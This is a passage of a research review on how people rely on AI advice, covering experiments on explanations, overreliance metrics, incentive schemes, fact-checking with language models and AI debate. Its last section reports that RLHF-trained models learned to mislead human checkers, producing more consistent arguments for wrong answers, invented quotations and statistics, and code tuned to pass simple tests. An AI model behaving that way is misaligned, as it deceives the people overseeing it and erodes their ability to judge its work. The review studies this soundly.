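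The effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. Wang and Yin wanted explanations to improve people's understanding of the model, show them when it was uncertain and help them trust it appropriately. Many of the explanations did none of these things on the task that people knew little about. This may be because someone who knows nothing about forests can't tell whether the model has a good reason for predicting spruce. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and people who feel they know about crime may not be good at predicting it.

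### Written reasons from language models

The explanations in these experiments were mostly highlighted words and bar charts. A language model can instead write out an argument, which might be easier to check. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with students, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

In the first, 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants chose the missing panel from eight options. They answered every puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Half of the session used written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, and the other half used heatmaps from a network built for such puzzles. This table combines the two:

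| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction improved people's accuracy but did not make them more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. The same people gave all three answers, so these results can't be due to differences in ability between groups.

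Because the order was fixed, people had already committed to an answer twice by the time they saw an explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The rise in confidence was small, and might have happened on a third look at the puzzle even without an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* used separate groups and found no evidence that explanations made people more confident than a prediction alone did.

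Cohen and colleagues also looked at 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of these and wrong in 98. In those 98, participants were right 34% of the time both after seeing the prediction and after seeing the explanation. So the explanations showed no sign of helping, even when people most needed to notice the AI's mistake.

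In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each. The group without AI help was right on 24.6% of them. The AI was right on 60%, and the four groups with its help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. The researchers selected the puzzles separately for each kind of help to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so some groups may have had harder puzzles than others, which limits what the results show about explanations.

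A much larger experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), tested whether it matters how persuasive the written reasons are. Its 320 participants predicted either incomes from census records or whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, partly to encourage people to read it.

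Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44). With 80 people in each condition and 20 decisions per person, the comparison should be precise to within three or four points, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The researchers had predicted before collecting data that persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but this didn't happen.

People who saw neutral explanations agreed with GPT-4o significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions (p = .03). An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong, which would explain why people's accuracy didn't rise too. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive had less effect on agreement than neutral ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting.

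GPT-4o was outperformed by 30% of participants who saw only its predictions, 31% of those given neutral explanations, and 23% and 24% of those given the two persuasive kinds. The differences between groups weren't significant. These percentages are also weak evidence about complementary performance, because with only 20 decisions a person could beat the AI by overruling it once or twice and getting lucky. Nobody worked without the AI, so we can't compare people's accuracy with what they could have managed alone.

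### An experiment where explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result in their third experiment, in which 80 students answered ten LSAT questions each. OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied the predictions, and the researchers again chose questions so that it was right on 60% of them. There were 20 people in each group:

| Help from the AI | Followed it when it was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
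|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points compared with the prediction-only condition. About 16 of those points came from people following GPT-5 more often when it was right, and the other 8 came from people getting more questions right when it was wrong. Following GPT-5 more often can't explain the 8-point gain. With these explanations, people also did better than GPT-5 alone.

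Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations worked here because a written argument suits a question about written arguments better than it suits a puzzle about shapes. That may be part of the reason, but the expert's explanations were also in words and helped much less.

The instructions to the language models may matter more. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice. For the LSAT, they asked GPT-5 to comment on every answer option and say how it related to the argument, so even when GPT-5 chose the wrong option, its explanation could contain something useful about the right one. The expert's explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where the explanation for each wrong answer was an argument a researcher had written in its favour. Such an argument gives readers little help in rejecting the answer.

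If this is right, GPT-5's explanations helped mainly by giving people information about the question, rather than about why GPT-5 chose its answer. The participants were science and engineering students recruited through university mailing lists. The researchers required good English but didn't test it, so a short paraphrase of each option could have helped some participants understand what it meant.

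There are also reasons to doubt the size of the gain. Each group had only twenty people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, so at least one set is probably a mistake. The experiment also had no group working without the AI, so it can't establish complementary performance. This matters because people shown only the AI's prediction scored 48.5%, well below the 60% they would have got by copying it. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, online workers answered about 67% of LSAT questions correctly without help. The new questions were probably a harder selection from the same set, but nobody has measured how well these students would have done on them alone.

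Other evidence on whether explanations can raise accuracy is mixed. In a 2024 experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues, explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms, which Marusich and colleagues cite as a sign that the effect depends on the task. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson that used LSAT questions. People did about 10% better with a language model's responses than without them, but when the model was equally likely to be right or wrong, they did 4% worse than the model alone.

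## Experiments on when people follow wrong advice

An explanation can make people more accurate overall and still make them worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. These results are invented:

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 10 | 78 |
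| With explanations | 76 | 4 | 80 |

With these explanations, people's overall accuracy rises slightly, but they catch 4 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 10. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show only the improvement. If the AI's errors were missed cancers, a hospital might well prefer not to use the explanations.

Researchers therefore count two kinds of mistake separately. *Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right:

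$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{wrong advice given}} \qquad \text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{right advice given}}$$

In the example, explanations reduce underreliance from 15% to 5% but raise overreliance from 50% to 80%. Appropriate reliance is the share of all advice that people treat correctly:

$$\text{appropriate reliance} = \frac{\text{right advice followed} + \text{wrong advice overridden}}{\text{all advice given}}$$

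On yes-or-no questions, appropriate reliance is the same as accuracy, so a paper can truthfully report that it improved even if people caught fewer errors than before.

These formulas score people by whether the advice they followed turned out to be right. But someone who follows an AI that is nearly always right will occasionally follow a wrong answer for a good reason. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was reasonable at the time.

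### What people would have answered alone

People often agree with an AI before they see its advice. If someone mistakes a genuine hotel review for a fake and the AI makes the same mistake, they will appear to have followed wrong advice, although the advice changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore require participants to answer once before the advice appears and again afterwards. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

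$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times people switched to the right advice}}{\text{times their first answer was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times people kept their right answer}}{\text{times their first answer was right and the advice wrong}}$$

Someone who always knew when to listen to the AI would score 1 on both. (In the earlier condition for complementary performance, $p$ is relative self-reliance and $q$ is 1 minus relative AI reliance.)

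Schemmer and colleagues used these ratios in an experiment with 200 online participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's prediction, and the other half also saw words highlighted by LIME. The AI was normally right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted words |
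|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in switching is borderline (p = .05), and the fall in keeping right answers is not significant (p = .54). These data are too imprecise to support Schemmer and colleagues' inference that explanations didn't simply make people follow the AI more often. They reason that people would then also have given up significantly more of their right answers. But judging by the published test statistic, the 95% interval for keeping right answers runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so the fall could be as large as the 9-point rise in switching.

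They also take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people who saw only the prediction kept their first answer 70.4% of the time when that answer was wrong, almost as often as when it was right. They seem to have stuck with what they had already decided rather than recognising wrong advice.

Having people answer before they see the advice may have caused some of this stubbornness. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first can anchor people to their own view, and that it may reduce overreliance by making them think first. Results from this design may therefore understate how often people follow wrong advice that they see immediately. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected answers in more than one step, while 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both).

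*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same two ratios to compare types of explanation. It reports that people switched to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed features (99% interval 0.3 to 32.9%). But people who saw examples also kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation (95% interval 1.0 to 24.6%). Both effects could be very small or very large, but together they suggest that examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

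### Judging the prices of used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question with written explanations from a recent language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All of them saw photographs, a list of specifications and the model's verdict, and half also saw a written explanation. Separately, the researchers showed half of the participants two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers selected cars so that the model's overall verdict was right on 75% of them.

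Each group had 60 people, who judged 16 cars each. The figures are percentages of all decisions, so the most that people could score in the first column is 75% and in the second 25%:

| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 50.8% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| One verdict, explained | 53.9% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Three verdicts | 54.1% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
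| Three verdicts, explained | 58.0% | 8.9% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points for people who saw one verdict and by 3.8 points for people who saw three. Across both groups, the improvement was just significant on the planned one-sided test (p = .025). It came from people following right advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

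Mishra and colleagues caution against reading the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, and their data support this. Given the interval around the result for wrong advice, the rate at which people overrode it could have fallen to about 31% or risen to about 44%, so explanations could have helped people catch errors a little, but probably not much.

Participants had some ability to recognise errors, since they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But because the AI was usually right, they overrode right advice more than twice as many times as wrong advice. Even the best group would have done better by accepting all the advice. Participants gave only one answer per car, with the advice already in view, so we can't tell how often the advice changed their minds.

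### Do explanations make an AI look competent?

One possible reason people follow more advice without getting better at judging it is that they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca and colleagues suspected this of participants who trusted an AI that listed the ingredients on a plate. If so, explanations should increase agreement with both right and wrong advice, even when the explanations contain nothing useful.

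The car experiment gives this account some support. The researchers made the AI equally accurate whether the photograph and specification verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, but people treated it as evidence. When the two verdicts agreed, seeing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Even outside the experiment, agreement between these verdicts would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the verdicts all came from the same model.

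In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, and then had a language model argue for one of the answers. A conversation with the model persuaded people substantially more often than a bare statement that the correct answer was A. The model was generally not much more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer than when it argued for the wrong one, except with people who were already very confident in their first answer. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

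*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between people's use of the AI's explanations and their use of the underlying evidence. People who reported relying more on the AI used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26), while people who used the evidence more reported relying on the AI less. These are only correlations, and people who already trust an AI may be more interested in its explanations.

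Other results fit less well with the idea that people take explanations as a sign of competence. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations had no effect on trust, which averaged 4.40 out of 7 with them and 4.45 without. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that tedious explanations produced no more overreliance than a prediction alone. This study is a weak test of that idea, though, because the researchers had deliberately removed features known to affect trust, and participants had already seen the AI make mistakes during training. Explanations may be more impressive to people who have never seen the AI fail.

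### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that people choose, perhaps without much thought, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer.

A formula from Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, makes a simple version of this choice precise. A person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem. Let $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ be the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\gamma$ the reward for a right answer, $\beta$ the penalty for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ the cost of the effort. Accepting is the better choice when

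$$\gamma P_{AI} - \beta(1-P_{AI}) \;\ge\; \gamma P_H - \beta(1-P_H) - \lambda$$

which simplifies to

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

If people earn 6 pence for a right answer, lose nothing for a wrong one and would give up a penny to avoid working out the answer themselves, it makes sense for them to accept answers from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are. So people might follow a good deal of wrong advice without misjudging the AI.

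Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort required and the rewards in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In their first study, 340 people solved small, medium or large mazes. Highlighted paths did not clearly change overreliance on the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a benefit on the medium ones. On the large, 50-by-50 mazes, tracing a highlighted path is much quicker than searching the maze. There, highlighted paths reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that they also improved accuracy.

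The second study replaced the highlights with written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher than with highlights, and an exploratory comparison found it no different from when people saw only the prediction. The researchers compared the highlight group from the first study with people they recruited later to see written directions, so the comparison between highlights and written directions was not randomized.

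In the third study, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made every mistake obvious. Nobody followed the AI's wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw these explanations, and each received about three wrong suggestions, but the result suggests that people reject advice when they can easily see that it is wrong.

In the fourth study, overreliance was also lower when people earned 50 cents for each correct answer than when they earned 1 cent. This fits the formula, since a larger reward makes effort more worthwhile.

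The fifth study tried to measure how much people value an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's prediction, or fewer for one that also came with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. People evidently value explanations that save them effort. But valuing an explanation doesn't necessarily mean overrelying less, since the first study found no clear reduction in overreliance on medium mazes.

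These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they are less convincing about why explanations so often fail to. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, classifying reviews was too easy and the explanations of LSAT questions were too hard to check. This is reasonable, but almost any failure could be explained in a similar way after the fact. To test the account properly, researchers would need to first measure how much effort the task and the explanation take, and then see whether overreliance falls.

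### Whether an explanation lets people check the answer

Mazes are also unusual because people can tell from the explanation alone whether the answer is right. If the path never crosses a wall, the exit must be correct. Fok and Weld argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify an answer, and that showing how the AI reached it is not enough. They also argue that for most tasks, no method of explanation makes answers easy to verify, so better explanations would bring only limited benefits.

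An explanation can be easy to read without helping people check the AI's answer. If LIME highlighted the word "luxury" in a hotel review (an invented example), people would see the highlight in a second, but it wouldn't show them whether the review was fake. Paying them to study it for longer wouldn't help. A buyer who reads that a used car has a scratched door can look for the scratch in the photograph, but still has to know how much scratches reduce the price. Mishra and colleagues think their explanations didn't help people catch errors partly because the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict without adding evidence about the car.

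The written maze directions show that being able to verify an answer isn't enough to prevent overreliance. They described the same path as the highlights, so anyone who followed them carefully would have run into a wall whenever the AI was wrong, but people overrelied on the AI about as much as they did with no explanation. An explanation probably has to let people test the answer and make testing it easier than solving the problem from scratch. GPT-5's comments on every option of an LSAT question, which helped students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, may have done both, because a reader can compare each comment with a short passage. But nobody measured whether the students did this.

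The hotel-review result doesn't fit easily with Fok and Weld's account, because people seemed to switch to right advice more often when they saw highlighted words, even though the words couldn't prove that the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that the explanations taught people something about fake reviews. People may also have found the highlights persuasive, which would fit the earlier idea that explanations work as a sign of competence. The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because it had no group with meaningless highlights. Lai and Tan included such a group and found that even random highlights made people agree with the AI more, though less than real ones did. People may therefore be responding to both the appearance of an explanation and its content.

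### Remedies and their costs

If explanations alone rarely help people catch errors, researchers can try changing how people use the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that such interventions improved appropriate reliance in 7 studies, worsened it in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. The interventions varied, so this tally can't show which ones work.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. These measures significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations.

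But forcing has several drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it also made people follow less of the AI's right advice, which offsets some of the benefit. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Forcing also mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, a psychological measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who don't enjoy it may most need help rejecting wrong answers.

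Telling people the right answer after each question can also make them less likely to accept advice from a model that has been wrong. Jones and colleagues varied whether a language model had argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the earlier questions. With feedback, people later accepted advice 67% of the time from a model that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they still accepted the always-wrong model's advice 48% of the time, no less often than the always-right model's (38%). People relied heavily on the advice from the beginning, rather than slowly learning to trust the good model, and stopped only when they found out that the advice was wrong.

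Researchers can easily give feedback in an experiment where they know the answers. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The experiment also used an AI that was wrong every time. People would take much longer to notice that an AI was wrong one time in five, and they still wouldn't know which of its answers were wrong.

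Holstein and colleagues tried paying people to think problems through themselves. By their formula, a bonus for solving a problem correctly without accepting the AI's answer offsets the effort when it equals $\lambda/P_H$, where $\lambda$ is the amount of money that would make up for the effort and $P_H$ is the person's chance of success. If a penny would make up for the effort and the person has a 50% chance of success, the bonus must be 2 pence. They tested two kinds of bonus with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or picked a category themselves.

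One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 3-pence bonus whenever they picked the correct category themselves. A third group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 6-pence bonus whenever they picked the correct category themselves on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photo | Bonus when AI is unsure |
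|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photos completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer without trying. The first row includes right answers as well as wrong ones, although Holstein and colleagues describe the reduction as less overreliance. On photographs where the AI usually beats people, acceptance fell from 73% to 30% with the bonus on every photograph, and to 52% with the targeted bonus. These drops probably include a good deal of underreliance.

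Some participants also cheated to collect the bonus, choosing to solve a photograph and then entering the AI's answer. Several said so afterwards. With a bonus on every photograph, participants chose to solve the photograph and then gave the AI's answer in 45% of responses, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of them may have honestly reached the same answer, since people who attempt more photographs will agree with the AI more often. The targeted bonus also made the task feel more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer photographs.

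It isn't clear that either bonus changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report that the 1-point gain from the targeted bonus was highly significant, with a standardised mean difference (the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation) of 0.09. With 60 people in each group, the usual formula gives

$$t = 0.09 \times \sqrt{\frac{60}{2}} \approx 0.5$$

which is nowhere near the 2 or so needed for significance, whereas the paper reports a value of 5.04. Its weighted analysis seems to have treated the data as coming from many more people than took part. The 7-point gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but the same calculation gives only about 1.4.

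## Experiments on checking a language model's answers

People judging the prices of used cars could compare the AI's output with photographs and specifications, but someone who asks a language model a factual question often has only the model's own text. That person has to decide whether the answer is true, rather than predict the model's next answer, and the explanation is fluent prose written by the same model. If the model gets a fact wrong, the same mistake can appear in both the answer and the explanation.

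The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be faithful to how it reached that answer, but many people assume they are. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine took its responses to be at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it got its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea. But an unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer, as long as the facts in it are true and relevant.

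### Model explanations against Wikipedia

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia articles in order to fool other people. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, read ten Wikipedia paragraphs relevant to each claim, then gave a verdict and a short explanation. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

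Each group of 16 people got a different kind of help, and each person judged 20 claims. The two middle columns divide the claims by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right, even for people who didn't see that verdict. Si and colleagues don't report the two totals marked "about", which are calculated from the other figures.

| Help | All claims | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
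| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | n/a |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for and against | about 69% | 73% | 56% | n/a |

People who saw explanations were as accurate overall as people who saw the Wikipedia paragraphs, and took less than half the time. But they accepted 65% of GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts, and did worse on those claims than people with no help.

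Si and colleagues had no prediction-only condition, so it isn't clear how much of this was due to the explanations. People could have scored 78% by copying every verdict, but they may have been somewhat selective. They agreed with right verdicts 26 points more often than people who had no help did, and with wrong verdicts only 14 points more often. With 16 people in a group, that difference could easily be chance.

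When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Its explanation then placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx, so a reader could notice the contradiction without already knowing anything about Hughes.

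Giving people the paragraphs as well as the explanation didn't significantly improve their accuracy on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, although they spent nearly three times as long on each claim.

### Links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues' main experiment included the comparison that Si and colleagues lacked. Its 308 participants answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw a response to each one from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers had prompted GPT-4o to justify both the right and the wrong answer to each question. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

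| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often. Kim and colleagues conclude that this applies to both right and wrong answers, but the evidence is stronger for right answers. When Theta was wrong, people's accuracy was 4.6 points lower with explanations. Taken alone, that fall has a 95% interval from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 2, if the responses are treated as independent. The evidence for the 10-point improvement from links is stronger than for this fall.

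Participants' ratings didn't help distinguish good explanations from bad ones. For how well explanations without links justified the answer, participants gave an average rating of 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

The best kind of response depends on how often the AI is right. If $A$ is the AI's accuracy, links alone give better results than links with an explanation when

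$$73.4A + 31.8(1-A) > 79.9A + 23.1(1-A)$$

which is true only if $A$ is below about 57%. By the same calculation, even an explanation without links beats links alone once $A$ exceeds about 75%. (This assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way.) So for a model that is usually right, adding an explanation to the links would raise people's overall accuracy while making them catch fewer of its mistakes.

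Participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of the tasks that had them, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't, though the ones who clicked may just have been more careful. The links were also unusually good, leading to real and mostly accurate pages even when Theta was wrong, because the researchers had asked for the wrong answers. A model that gives a wrong answer because it has read a bad page would presumably link to that page.

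Contradictions seem to have helped here too. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil had 213 million of South America's 430 million people, which is about half, but the conclusion was that it had more than two thirds. People agreed with 83% of the consistent responses and 70% of the contradictory ones, even though the contradictory explanations showed that the answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues hadn't assigned contradictions at random, so the difference may only mean that those three questions were easier.

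### Arguments for both answers

Si and colleagues tested whether people would accept fewer wrong answers if the model explained both sides. They showed one group two explanations for each claim, one of why it was true and one of why it was false. On claims where GPT-3.5's usual verdict was wrong, this group was right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw a one-sided explanation. But where the verdict was right, the group's accuracy was 73%, compared with 87% for the one-sided group. By these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 60% of the time. Some of the difference may come from hiding the verdict, since people who saw both sides had no single answer to copy.

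Opposing explanations can leave readers with no way to choose between them. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, GPT-3.5 wrote in one explanation that he ranks third and in the other that he ranks fifth, attributing both to Wikipedia. Fifth is correct, but a reader could not tell that from the two explanations.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let people check arguments against a source text. The questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Freelance writers, standing in for an AI, wrote a short argument for each answer and picked supporting passages from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. The passages made them more accurate, but adding the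 arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

The two arguments didn't respond to each other, which Parrish and colleagues thought might be the problem. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments, extended the time to five minutes and used only the 16 best of 32 judges. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with just the story and passages, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, which is not a significant difference. The arguments also showed no benefit when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

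*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories and got a much more positive result. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The 21 human judges never saw the story, but a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, 78% when a single copy of the model argued for one answer, which Khan and colleagues call consultancy, and 60% when they had only the question and the two answers.

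### Why the debate results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the teams compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues' judges had the story and the selected passages whether or not they saw arguments. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story, so the debate was their only source of quotations from it. Some of the improvement from 60% to 88% must come from those quotations, but no group of human judges saw them without the arguments. The results are therefore compatible, because debate can help by supplying evidence that people lack even though arguments may add little to evidence they already have.

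That doesn't explain why debate beat consultancy, which also came with verified quotations. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no reason to quote the passages that count against it, but an opponent in a debate does. Khan and colleagues found that judges did badly mainly when the consultant was wrong, most often because they failed to get it to reveal key quotations. The experiment assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. If the consultant were usually right, as GPT-3.5 was on the Wikipedia claims, debate would have a smaller advantage, or perhaps none.

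Time may also matter. Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of work for 6,476 judgements, or more than nine minutes each. Their judges also had longer texts, up to 900 words per debate, while the writers in Parrish and colleagues' first study were limited to 500 characters per argument.

Interaction between judges and debaters is a less likely explanation. Some of Khan and colleagues' judges could question the debaters between rounds, and they were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript. Extra rounds of rebuttal don't seem decisive either. Counter-arguments made no difference in Parrish and colleagues' second study. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used a language model as the judge, found that one-turn debates were as good as two-turn ones.

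Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story and the judge would never know, which is roughly what happened with Joe Torre.

### Models trained on human approval

The models in the experiments described so far were not specifically rewarded for misleading the people checking them. Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high scores from the reward model. If people rate convincing mistakes highly, this training could make a model's mistakes more convincing.

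*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One, a version of Meta's Llama 2, answered questions about the same kind of stories and argued for its answers. The other wrote computer programs. For the question-answering model, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated general human preferences and one trained on judgements of this specific task. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

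Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to check each answer against the story, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed people's judgements a good deal:

| | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
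| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, people judged answers less accurately than chance. Their approval rate for wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points, but their overall approval rate rose by only 6, so they probably also rejected more correct answers.

People still made an effort to check the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which people easily noticed. The trained model's invented evidence was also more believable. In one case it made up quotations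 full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

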